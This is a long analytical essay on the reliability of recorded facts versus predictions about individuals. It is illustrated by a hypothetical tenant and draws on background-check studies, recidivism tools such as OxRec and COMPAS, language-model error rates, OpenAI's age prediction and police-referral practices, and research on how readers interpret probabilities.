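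Outcome indistinguishability, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2021, extends this idea. Suppose a computer replaces the real outcomes in the list of tenants with new ones generated from the model's probabilities. The model passes if no test from a chosen set can distinguish the real outcomes from the generated ones. In stricter versions, the tests can also use the model's predictions or even its code.

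Even a very strict version could not show that the model had found everyone's true probability. Roth and colleagues compare two worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God chose half the days at random before time began, and it is certain to rain on those days. The weather records would look the same in both.

### What a person can do about the disagreement that remains

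After reconciliation, the models may agree on 99% of people and still disagree about a particular applicant. Roth and colleagues discuss such a man, whom they call Kasey. They cannot determine his true probability, but they can guarantee that the models disagree about few people. Because such cases are rare, an institution can have experts examine them, or use whichever prediction is more favourable to the applicant. A landlord who used the more favourable prediction would assign Dana a probability of 20% if his models still disagreed about her.

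They also describe a "contestable" model, which comes with a set of data for checking complaints. Anyone can name a group for which they think the predictions are wrong. If the group is large enough and the average error big enough, the model has to change. This partly solves the problem that Dana cannot disprove a forecast about herself. A tenants' association could show that people with old convictions and steady jobs miss far fewer payments than the model predicts, and Dana's score would then fall along with the rest of the group's. She could not bring a complaint about her score alone, because one person is too small a group.

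### Probabilities about past events

The reference class problem affects claims about past events too, because the weight of trace evidence, such as a misspelling, can depend on how common it is in a group. Suppose the anonymous forum posts contain an odd misspelling that Dana also makes, and that before considering it, each of the forum's 2,000 users is equally likely to have written them. If one person in 1,000 makes this mistake, about two other users will too, and the probability that Dana is the author is about one in three. But the mistake may be more common among people who went to school where she did. If most of the forum's users come from that area and one in 50 users makes the mistake, about 40 others will match and the probability falls to about 2%.

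A past event also has no true probability that someone could measure. Dawid quotes President Obama, who called the raid that killed Osama bin Laden "a 55/45 situation" because nobody could say definitely that bin Laden was in the compound. Nobody could repeat the situation to check whether 55% was right. Dawid suggests that a civil court's finding that something is more likely than not may also be best understood as a personal probability.

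The difficulty of applying group rates to individuals is therefore a poor reason to demand stronger evidence for predictions than for inferences about the past. However, records can sometimes remove the difficulty for inferences about the past. If the forum released its account records, the group used to estimate the probability would no longer matter, whereas a landlord who wants a figure for Dana today has to choose a group.

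## How often recorded facts and predictions about people are wrong

Studies of background checks have found so many mistakes in supposedly recorded facts that a landlord should check both Dana's 30% score and the line about her fraud conviction. He may distrust the score but accept the conviction without checking it, because a conviction is a matter of record and a forecast sounds like guesswork.

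### Private background checks

In *Systemic Failures in Background Check Reporting Is Ruining Lives*, Accurso describes how the researchers Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart compared three versions of the criminal records of 101 people in New Jersey. Legal aid organisations referred the participants, all of whom had faced at least one criminal charge. For each person, the researchers obtained the official state record, a background check from a consumer reporting agency and a report from a "people search" website. They also reviewed the records with each participant in an interview.

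| | Regulated background check | People-search website |
|---|---|---|
| Charges missing, out of 1,323 on the state records | 672 (51%) | 1,065 (80%) |
| Charges reported that were not on the state records | 472 | 715 |
| Those charges as a share of all charges reported | 42% | 73% |
| People with at least one such charge | 60% | 50% |
| People with at least one charge missing | 90% | 92% |

The regulated checks reported 1,123 charges. Of these, 651 were among the 1,323 real charges, and the other 472 (42%) did not match the official record.

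The mistakes were unevenly spread. One man's state record listed two drug felonies, from 1986 and 1991. His regulated background check added 78 false charges, including five for armed robbery. These made up about a sixth of all the false charges on the regulated checks.

Most of the difference between the official and private records probably comes from how each links a charge to a person. New Jersey links its records to people's fingerprints as well as their names, according to the University of Maryland's *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out*. Private companies rely on combinations of names, aliases, birthdays and states. One participant lost a job over a conviction in another state for assaulting a police officer. The conviction belonged to a man with the same name and birthday, and three of the same last four digits in his Social Security number. The court's record may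 have been accurate, but it was matched to the wrong person.

Other reports left out how a case had ended. Prosecutors charged one woman with attempted murder after a minor collision with a police officer's car, and a judge dismissed the charge. Her background check still listed two counts of attempted murder, and she said landlords and employers routinely turned her down.

These figures do not mean that Dana's conviction has a 42% chance of being false. The sample was small, and some participants may have gone to legal aid because their records were already causing trouble. The official records can also contain mistakes, and a real charge from another state might look false when checked against New Jersey's files. The study also left out people who had never faced a charge, for whom any charge in a background check would be false.

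### *TransUnion v. Ramirez*

A match on name alone is even less reliable. *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (Kavanaugh, 2021) describes a product that the credit bureau TransUnion began selling in 2002 to warn businesses when a customer's name appeared on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. At the time of the lawsuit, the software compared only first and last names.

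In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. His credit report said that his name matched one on the US Treasury's sanctions list, and the salesman refused to sell to him, saying he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car instead.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar letters from TransUnion about a possible match. The company had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses within about seven months. The Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 could sue over the company's failure to use reasonable procedures, because the other alerts had stayed in its internal files.

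Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the product generated many false positives, but these numbers do not give an error rate. The rate could be very high even if the list itself had no mistakes. For example, if a man on the list shares his name with 500 other Americans, and all 501 apply for credit, 500 of the 501 alerts will be about the wrong person.

The alert on Ramirez's report was also literally true, since the names matched, so a fact-checker who looked only at the wording would have found no error. But TransUnion sold the alert to help businesses avoid people on the list, so the salesman read it as a statement about Ramirez himself.

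### What AI systems get wrong about people

OpenAI has tested its models with PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly available facts about people. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that, with web browsing, its o3 model answered 2.4% of the questions incorrectly and ChatGPT agent answered 4.3% incorrectly. Without browsing, o3 answered 33% incorrectly, according to OpenAI's April 2025 system card for the model.

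Looking facts up removed more than nine in ten of o3's errors. The gap is similar on SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions on varied subjects. With browsing, o3 got 4.6% wrong. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives error rates of 49% and 52% for two versions of GPT-5, which suggests that they were answering from memory.

When a model makes very few errors, mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can noticeably affect its measured error rate. OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent's more thorough research sometimes exposed possible flaws in how SimpleQA was graded, for instance where Wikipedia may have been inaccurate, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct.

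Models make more mistakes in longer answers to ordinary users. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports results for conversations on all topics:

| Model, with browsing | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

The same o3 model that was wrong on 2.4% of PersonQA questions got 12.7% of its claims wrong here. Small risks also add up over a report. If a report on Dana contained eight factual statements, each with a 4.5% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be:

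1 − 0.955⁸ ≈ 31%

Most of those errors might be minor, since fewer than 5% of gpt-5-thinking's responses contained a major one.

These models are now old. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a different test, using conversations in which users had reported factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer mistakes than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were difficult, so the results don't show how often Astra is wrong in normal use.

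PersonQA also covers people with publicly available facts. A search for Dana's name may return pages about several people who share it, and a model that accurately copies a page about the wrong person makes the same mistake as TransUnion.

### How the Dutch probation service misused OxRec

Predictions can be wrong for equally mundane reasons. The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and judges about suspects and offenders. In 2018 it began using OxRec, a program developed at the University of Oxford, to estimate the chance that someone will reoffend. The Dutch version uses 13 characteristics, including age, employment, drug misuse and earlier violence. It gives a percentage and a category of low, medium or high, which both automatically appear in the probation report. Staff used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

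The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (2026), in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, found that the service had never applied OxRec correctly. Its software had contained three defects since 2018:

1. It swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people who had not been in prison. This made the scores too low for prisoners and too high for the others.
2. It treated prisoners who had served less than six months as if they had not been in prison.
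3. It used the wrong weight for drug problems. For general reoffending, the weight was 0.512 instead of 0.571, so people with drug problems received scores that were too low.

The first two defects cancelled out for prisoners with short sentences, because the software put these prisoners in the wrong group but then applied the formula meant for prisoners to that group.

The service had also left out two of the original characteristics. To avoid discrimination, it ignored whether a person had a migration background and gave everyone 30.75% of the weight that OxRec attaches to having one. The University of Oxford had built the tool on data from Swedish prisoners, 30.75% of whom had a migration background. The service also treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, so people with psychosis received scores that were too low.

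The inspectorate explains that removing a characteristic properly means recalculating all the weights, because each depends on the others. The service could have done this with the data it had collected since 2018, but did not.

### What the 21% means

To estimate the effect of these problems, the inspectorate ran every possible combination of characteristics, more than 2.9 million, through both the version of OxRec the service used and the version the developers intended.

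| Category given by the service's version | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The category for general reoffending was therefore wrong for about 21% of combinations, and usually too low. The category for violent reoffending was wrong for about 6%. Swapping the formulas for prisoners and other people caused fewer wrong categories there because the formulas differ less for violent crime.

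A third figure appears in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, a written exchange in the Dutch parliament (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026). Struijs, a member of parliament, referred to errors in about a quarter of cases. Van Bruggen, the junior justice minister, replied with the 21% and 6% figures. The quarter seems to be a loose rounding of the 21%.

The simulation counted each combination once, however rare it was, so these figures are not shares of real people. Suppose half the combinations described former prisoners, and 32% of those and 10% of the rest were put in the wrong category. The overall figure would be 21%, but it would fall to about 12% if former prisoners made up only a tenth of the real cases. The simulation also included the two missing characteristics, so the three software defects alone do not account for the 21%.

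The inspectorate compared one formula with another, so the 21% figure isn't the share of predictions that turned out to be false. The comparison also can't show which formula came closer to what people went on to do.

### Why nobody noticed for years

OxRec's developers had tested its published formula on data about 15,401 Dutch people before the service started using it, but the defects were in the service's own software. The service lacked adequate software tests and never repeated the validation. The inspectorate also found that no single person or body was responsible for the algorithms.

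The wrong scores looked reasonable because the errors were small. When the software underestimated the risk of general reoffending, it was off by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and when it overestimated the risk, it was off by an average of 6.2. A probation officer can't tell that a score of 34% should have been 39%. The mistake would not be clear from the person's later behaviour either, because some people with either score reoffend and others do not.

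Staff could not see how much each characteristic had contributed to a score, and a training podcast told them that their own judgment was about as reliable as tossing a coin. The podcast suggested that they might change their assessment if the score was only a point or two from the category they had chosen. In 2023 and 2024, their final judgment matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases. Staff saw OxRec's result just before giving their own, so this agreement does not confirm that the tool worked.

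The inspectorate told the service about its first findings in July 2025. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026. Probation officers continued to assess the risk of reoffending, with measures such as checks by a colleague. The service intends to bring OxRec back after checking all the software and investigating possible discrimination. The ministry says nobody can now establish whether the defects changed any advice or sentence, because that would require reconstructing the officers' judgments.

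### How accurate recidivism scores are when they work

A correct version of OxRec would still make many mistakes. Researchers often measure such tools by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. The AUC is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect tool.

OxRec's AUC was 0.75 among the Swedish prisoners and 0.68 in the Dutch validation, so it ranked about a third of the Dutch pairs the wrong way round. The Dutch figure may be lower partly because the Dutch version defined 11 of the 13 characteristics differently. For example, it counted voluntary work and looking after children as having a job.

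The AUC measures only ranking, not calibration. OxRec substantially overestimated how many Dutch people would reoffend. Its developers lowered everyone's score in the same way, which made the average match the observed rate but left the ranking unchanged. This adjustment could still leave scores too high or too low for particular groups.

The label on a risk score can also mislead. Dutch probation officers use another tool, the STATIC-99R, for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. It had an AUC of 0.74 in a Dutch study of men from 1995 to 2002, but the study did not check its calibration. A risk is labelled "high" from 19.6% on the STATIC-99R, but only above 50% for general reoffending on OxRec. Officers see the STATIC-99R category without a percentage, so they could easily assume that "high" means the same thing on both tools.

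COMPAS, the program in *State v. Loomis*, performs similarly. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, studied 7,214 defendants in Florida. For about 65% of them, COMPAS correctly predicted whether the police would arrest them again within two years. A simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was right for about 67%. Predicting no new arrest for everyone would have been right for 55%, since 45% were arrested again.

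### The Fragile Families Challenge

Better software does not necessarily solve this problem. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when a child in the family was 15, including the child's school grades, eviction and whether the child's main carer had lost a job. The teams had almost 13,000 pieces of information about more than 4,000 families, collected from the child's birth to the age of nine.

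*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) scored the predictions with R², which is 0 for predicting the average for everybody and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

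Lundberg and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They separate two sources of error. Some error arises because a model has too few examples to learn the pattern in its data, and better methods or a larger sample can reduce it. The rest arises because the data lack something that matters, such as an event that has not happened yet, and no model can remove it without new information.

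The contest took place before modern language models, so AI may now be able to score higher. But the second kind of error applies to any system. If Dana's employer closes next spring, a landlord's model cannot take that into account today unless its data contains some sign of the closure.

### What language models infer from text

Language models are good at inferring some things about people. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) asked GPT-4 to infer attributes such as age, location and income from comments by 520 Reddit users. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. But human readers had supplied the correct answers by studying the same users' profiles, so the test partly measured whether GPT-4 agreed with them.

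Personality is harder to infer. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2024) compared models' ratings of users' personalities, based on their Facebook posts, with the users' answers to a personality questionnaire. The average correlation was 0.29, so the ratings accounted for about 8% of the variation in the answers.

In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) warn against assuming that AI can infer "everything from everything". They worry that people who believe this will give up on laws that protect particular kinds of data, such as health records. They argue that many impressive claims depend on "conceptual overfitting", forcing a complicated idea to fit data that represent it poorly or are unrelated to it.

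AI can make remarkable inferences, such as AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure, but AlphaFold's developers could build on a mature scientific understanding of how proteins form. A company that infers someone's employability from a video interview has much less theory to rely on.

The results for personality support this criticism better than the results for location do. Someone who mentions a tram line and a local football club has left real clues to where they live, and a guess can be checked against their address. "Reliable tenant" is closer to a personality trait, and there is no such record to check it against.

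### Digital twins

A digital twin in this sense is a language model given information about a person and asked to answer as that person would. A landlord could ask Dana's twin whether she would pay her rent before other bills.

Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The twins gave the same answers as their originals to about 69% of the questions in a social survey. The people themselves repeated their own answers only 81% of the time when asked again two weeks later. The widely quoted accuracy of 85% is the first figure divided by the second:

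0.69 / 0.81 ≈ 0.85

Twins given only basic demographic facts scored 71% on the same measure. The interviews helped, but much of the accuracy came from demographic information.

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng et al., 2025) found weaker results. It compared people's answers with those of their digital twins on 164 outcomes across 19 studies, and the average correlation was only about 0.2. Detailed personal information made the twins better at predicting how people would differ from one another, but not much better at predicting a person's exact answer.

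The two results are compatible. If 70% of people agree with a statement, a twin that always agrees will match 70% of them without telling them apart. A correlation measures whether the twin captures the differences between people, which a landlord choosing between applicants would want to know. Most of these questions were also about opinions and choices in a survey, so a twin that reproduced Dana's attitude to debt perfectly could still be wrong about whether she would pay.

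### Confidence about facts and confidence about people

An error rate matters less if the system's confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects. The average gap was less than one percentage point after the first stage of training, but about seven points after the later training that made the model more useful as an assistant.

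In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) gave 17 models descriptions of people from US census data and asked them about things the descriptions did not settle, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000. The models' probabilities contained useful information but were badly calibrated. Models given only the first stage of training were underconfident, while those trained further as assistants were overconfident.

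Predictions about people differ from recorded facts because even a perfect reasoner would be unsure of them. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain age, job and education earn more than $50,000. From those details alone, the right probability for each of them is 60%, but a model trained to choose an answer may give 95%. The same model could justifiably be almost certain of when a famous person was born.

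This comparison suggests that a model's confidence about facts is a poor guide to its confidence about behaviour. The evidence is indirect because income is a present fact rather than future conduct, and the models in both studies are old. A landlord would need to test the current model on real tenants before relying on its percentages.

### Why the error rates cannot simply be ranked

These figures are shares of different things, and the researchers checked them against different standards, so they can't be directly ranked from PersonQA's 2.4% upwards.

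| Result | Share of what | Checked against |
|---|---|---|
| 42% false, regulated background checks | Charges reported | New Jersey's official records |
| 2.4% wrong, o3 with browsing | Questions about people | Publicly available facts |
| 21% in a different category, OxRec | Possible combinations of characteristics | The intended formula |
| 35% wrong, COMPAS | Defendants | New arrests within two years |

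Base rates also differ. If 2% of tenants miss a payment, a model that predicts everyone will pay is wrong only 2% of the time but is useless. No equally simple strategy works on PersonQA. Base rates affect background checks too, because the same careless matching makes a larger share of the reported charges false among people with few real charges.

Studies of reoffending usually count arrests or convictions because nobody can observe every crime. Suppose that 40 of 100 people commit another offence and the police arrest 20 of them. A tool that gave each person a 20% risk of reoffending would look calibrated even though the true rate was 40%. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will also seem more likely to reoffend than equally law-abiding people elsewhere. Testing the tool against more arrests would not reveal these errors.

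Decisions based on a prediction can also change the outcome. If a judge orders treatment for someone with a high risk score and the treatment works, the score will look too high.

A prediction can also be wrong in more than one way. When the researchers turned COMPAS scores into yes-or-no predictions, 35% were wrong. Dana's 30% is not a yes-or-no prediction, so it needs a calibration check instead.

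### Whether the type of statement predicts its reliability

Whether a statement is a recorded fact or a prediction is a poor guide to how reliable it is. One model's error rate on facts about people was 33% when it could not look them up and 2.4% when it could. Regulated background checks, which are supposed to report records, contained hundreds of charges that the official records did not. Some predictions are far safer, such as predicting that a tenant who has paid on time for 20 years will pay next month.

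Whether a statement is a recorded fact or a prediction better indicates how reliable a system could become. The landlord's supplier can remove nearly all doubt about whether the court convicted Dana by checking the court's own file and confirming her identity. No check today can remove as much doubt about whether she will pay next year's rent, because that depends partly on events that have not happened yet.

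## How AI systems can present the two kinds of statement, and what readers do with them

The landlord's system could make the difference between a recorded fact and a prediction visible by putting each statement about Dana through five steps before he reads it:

1. Find a source, and confirm that it supports the statement and concerns the right Dana.
2. Tag the statement as recorded, inferred or predicted.
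3. Attach a probability that has passed a calibration check, and name the reference class behind it.
4. Withhold the statement if the landlord's purpose does not justify it.
5. Set a date after which nobody should rely on it.

Suppose the landlord is deciding whether to let the flat, and the system puts the chance that Dana wrote the forum posts at 60%.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| A court register shows that Dana has a fraud conviction from 2021. | **Recorded.** The register lists a 2021 fraud conviction for someone with Dana's name, date of birth and former address. Check again before any later decision. |
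| Dana probably wrote a series of anonymous posts on a housing forum. | Nothing. The system withholds the inference. |
| Dana has a 30% chance of missing a rent payment within a year. | **Predicted.** Of 1,000 past tenants with this score, about 300 missed a payment within a year. Use only for offering budgeting help. Expires in 12 months. |

The system withholds the inference about the posts because 60% is below the 75% threshold for refusing someone a flat, assuming that a mistake about the posts is as serious as a mistake about the rent. It keeps the rent forecast because 30% is well above the 5% threshold for offering help.

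### Where the steps can fail

A name and a date of birth may not be enough to identify someone. If 20,000 people share Dana's name and their births are spread evenly over 50 years, about one other person will also share her date of birth, so the revised statement includes her former address. If her name were rare, her name and date of birth would probably be enough.

Tagging fails when a statement's origin has already been lost, for example because an earlier program stored an inference as a fact. The system would then tag the inference "recorded" and make the mistake more convincing. Tagging only the predictions may also lead readers to trust the untagged statements too much. In 2020 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried a warning, people became more inclined to believe the false headlines without one. A landlord who sees a caution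 beside the rent forecast may likewise assume that someone has verified everything else.

The probability can be out of date or based on tenants in another city. Withholding the inference is difficult because the rent score may have used the forum posts as an input, in which case the landlord would still be acting on the inference without seeing it. He could also say he wants the forecast for budgeting help and then use it to refuse Dana the flat. If he has pasted the forecast into a spreadsheet, an expiry date won't remove that copy.

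### Separating information from judgment in intelligence reports

American intelligence analysts already work under rules like these. *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, is a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. It tells analysts to distinguish clearly between their underlying information, their assumptions and their judgments. They should also explain what would follow if an assumption proved wrong, and which new developments would change their minds.

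Analysts who express a likelihood in words have to take them from a fixed scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, Dana is "unlikely" to miss a payment. The same word covers both 21% and 44%, so it is too coarse for a landlord who counts only his own losses and refuses anyone whose risk is above 23%.

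The directive also distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which is how strong the analyst thinks the basis for a judgment is, and bars analysts from stating both in the same sentence. A reader told "We have high confidence that Dana is unlikely to miss a payment" could merge the two into a single impression of safety. It would be clearer to give the 30% likelihood in one sentence and explain in another that it rests on data from 1,000 tenants in her city, or from ten tenants somewhere else.

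A scale helps only if readers use it. In 2019 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people statements containing these terms and asked what probability each term conveyed. Without the scale, people's answers matched it 32% of the time. Printing the range in brackets after each term raised this to 66%. Putting the scale behind a link, or in a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, helped much less. So a landlord who has to click to find out what "unlikely" means will probably keep using his own definition.

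ICD 203 is less useful for deciding when to withhold an inference. It directs analysts not to avoid difficult judgments merely to reduce the risk of being wrong, which makes sense when their readers need warning of an attack. But it also limits personal information to what a specific analytic purpose requires. That limit is closer to what Dana needs, because an inference about her forum posts could be accurate and still not belong in a report about rent.

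### Observations and risk assessments in health records

Software can store facts and predictions as separate types of record. FHIR, a standard that hospitals' computer systems use to exchange records, has one record type for observations, such as a blood pressure reading, and another for risk assessments. HL7's *Resource RiskAssessment*, part of a draft of the standard's sixth release, describes the risk assessment type, which has fields for the person concerned, who or what made the assessment, the method, the data used, the predicted outcome, its probability, the period the probability covers and the reasoning.

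Dana's rent forecast would fit this form almost perfectly, but the form requires only a status, such as "final", and the person concerned. A supplier could leave the method, data, probability and period blank and still produce a valid record.

The boundary between risk assessments and observations is also not firm. HL7 calls risk assessments a specialised kind of observation and allows software to store a single risk as an ordinary observation, although it recommends against this. Implementers have found the choice confusing. In *Risk Assessment vs Observation*, Dolin (2020) asked other developers which type to use for a patient's risk of kidney failure. If one hospital stores such risks as observations and another does not, a program that searches the first hospital's observations will find forecasts among the test results.

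The probability field can hold a percentage as a plain decimal of up to 100, so a program that writes 0.3 for "30%" records a risk of 0.3%. The draft adds an option to store the percent sign with the number and recommends using it.

### What OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to infer

Developers of language models have also drawn lines between inferences. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) deals with a model that could listen to people speak, and so might draw conclusions from their voices. It separates two kinds of request:

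- An "ungrounded inference" is one that the audio alone could not support, such as the speaker's intelligence, religion, personality or criminal history. OpenAI trained the model to refuse these.
- A "sensitive trait attribution" is one that the audio could plausibly support, such as an accent or nationality. OpenAI trained the model to answer with a hedge, for instance that someone sounds British.

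Criminal history is on the list of refusals even though it is clearly a recorded fact. The rule therefore depends on how the claim relates to the source rather than on the type of claim. If a landlord plays the model a recording of Dana's voice and asks about convictions, the model should refuse, because a voice is not evidence of a conviction. A model given the court register could answer the same question. This rule is better than one that permits facts and forbids inferences, because it also excludes factual claims made without evidence.

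In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, the share of requests that the model handled correctly rose from 60% in an early version to 84% in the released one. This measure combines refusals with hedged answers, so it does not show how often the model guessed at something like a criminal record. GPT-4o is an old model, and the results apply only to it.

### Inferring a user's age

OpenAI also uses inferences about its own users. Since August 2026, it has placed people in a restricted version of ChatGPT if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. The company calls this age prediction, but the estimate is an inference about a present fact, which a birth certificate can settle.

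ChatGPT's software estimates a user's age from how long the account has existed, when the user is active, what they tend to talk about and what age they have given. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the estimate can override a date of birth the user supplied, and can change later. An adult whose age the software misjudges can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, which deletes it within seven days. Once Persona has verified someone's age, OpenAI stops estimating it.

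So an inference overrides a weak record (an unverified date of birth), and a strong record overrides the inference. This is reasonable because an adult placed in the teen version loses some features only until the check is complete, whereas a child in the adult version may lose protections that matter. A fairly low probability that the user is a child is therefore enough to justify using the teen version. The landlord could similarly treat a weak match with the court register as a reason to ask Dana for a document rather than to refuse her.

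However, the fallback is not always a record. OpenAI says it receives either a date of birth or "an age prediction" from Persona, so a user who sends only a selfie may be replacing one estimate with another.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often its first estimate of a user's age is wrong. The company has promised regular safety reports from early 2027, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that it has not committed to including error rates for age prediction. Even a correct estimate helps only if the protections work. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's account without triggering a parental alert.

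### When OpenAI reports a user to the police

The stakes are much higher when a company infers that a user may kill someone. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. Staff reviewed the account and banned the user but did not tell the police. In February 2026, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence to explain why the company had not reported the account (O'Leary, 2026). Reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in it. The company had since made its criteria more flexible, so that it could report an account even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported this account under the new criteria.

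News coverage such as Q107's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* also reported the change. But O'Leary dated it to "several months ago", so OpenAI had loosened the criteria before the shooting, not in response to it. After the shooting, she offered a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who open new accounts (as the killer had done) and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

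OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company reviews flagged conversations. Software flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and the more serious cases are investigated further using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

A plan already exists and leaves evidence, such as a named school or a question about its opening hours, while a risk is a prediction. When OpenAI stopped requiring a target, means and timing, it kept the words "imminent" and "credible" but accepted a different kind of evidence for them.

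Invented figures show what such a change can cost. Suppose 100 of 100 million users are planning an attack, and the software flags 90 of them along with one in every 10,000 of the others:

| | Real plots | Innocent users | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by software | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Reported under strict criteria | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| Reported under looser criteria | 81 | 300 | 21% |

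The looser criteria catch nine more plots but send the police to 200 more innocent people. They are worth using if missing a plot is more than about 22 times as bad as a wrongful report, and many people would put the ratio far higher. Even so, treating each report as probably true would be wrong.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. As Rijo points out, the company did not disclose how many led to charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters, so nobody can fill in the last column of the table with real numbers. In one case, OpenAI passed information to the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies, which would mean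 they had a recorded fact with half of its context missing.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. In these reports, the company passes on content it has found, which someone else can examine. By contrast, when it reports a risk of violence, the police can read the conversation but can't check whether the user would have acted.

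British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 over its failure to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). In a column for a Korean news site, the lawyer Jeong Ho-seon (2026) writes that the law can require a company to report an account even when it falls below the company's own threshold. Jeong adds that a company that looks for danger may take on more liability than one that never looks, which gives companies a reason not to look.

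Some responses need less certainty than a call to the police. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI will restrict practical information about weapons for teenagers even when a question "appears harmless". That rule still depends on a guess about the user's age, but not about their intentions.

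### The Wells effect

Careful presentation achieves little if readers ignore it or react to something else. In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells published the experiments behind the Wells effect. He asked people to decide a lawsuit about a dog run over by a bus. Some read that the Blue Bus Company ran 80% of the buses on that road. Others read that an attendant, who was right 80% of the time, had identified the bus as blue. Both groups thought it about 80% likely that one of the company's buses had run over the dog, but about two thirds of the second group held the company liable, compared with about one in ten of the first.

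Another pair of versions raises a greater concern about AI systems. In one, tyre tracks matched 80% of the Blue Bus Company's buses and 20% of its rival's. In the other, an official said he believed a blue bus was responsible, based on the tracks and a method that was 80% accurate. People were more willing to find the company liable in the second version, although the official had added only his conclusion.

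Wells suggested that evidence sways a verdict when its truth seems to depend on what happened. If the bus was not blue, the official was wrong to say it was, but the figures for the tracks are just as accurate. The sensitivity account that Enoch and his co-authors later proposed is similar.

A language model can easily turn a statistic about a group into a flat claim about one person. "Dana wrote the posts" will probably persuade a landlord more readily than "80% of the people who write like this are from Dana's part of town", even if the model has no other evidence. Naming the group that the statistic describes restores the caution that a flat claim removes. That caution may not always be justified, because readers may also reject a good statistic in favour of a less reliable witness.

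### Does stating uncertainty change what people do?

The way a probability is worded can change how readers act on it. In a study published in 2000, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. When the clinicians read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence, 21% refused to discharge him. When they read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused. The second wording apparently made them picture the violent patients.

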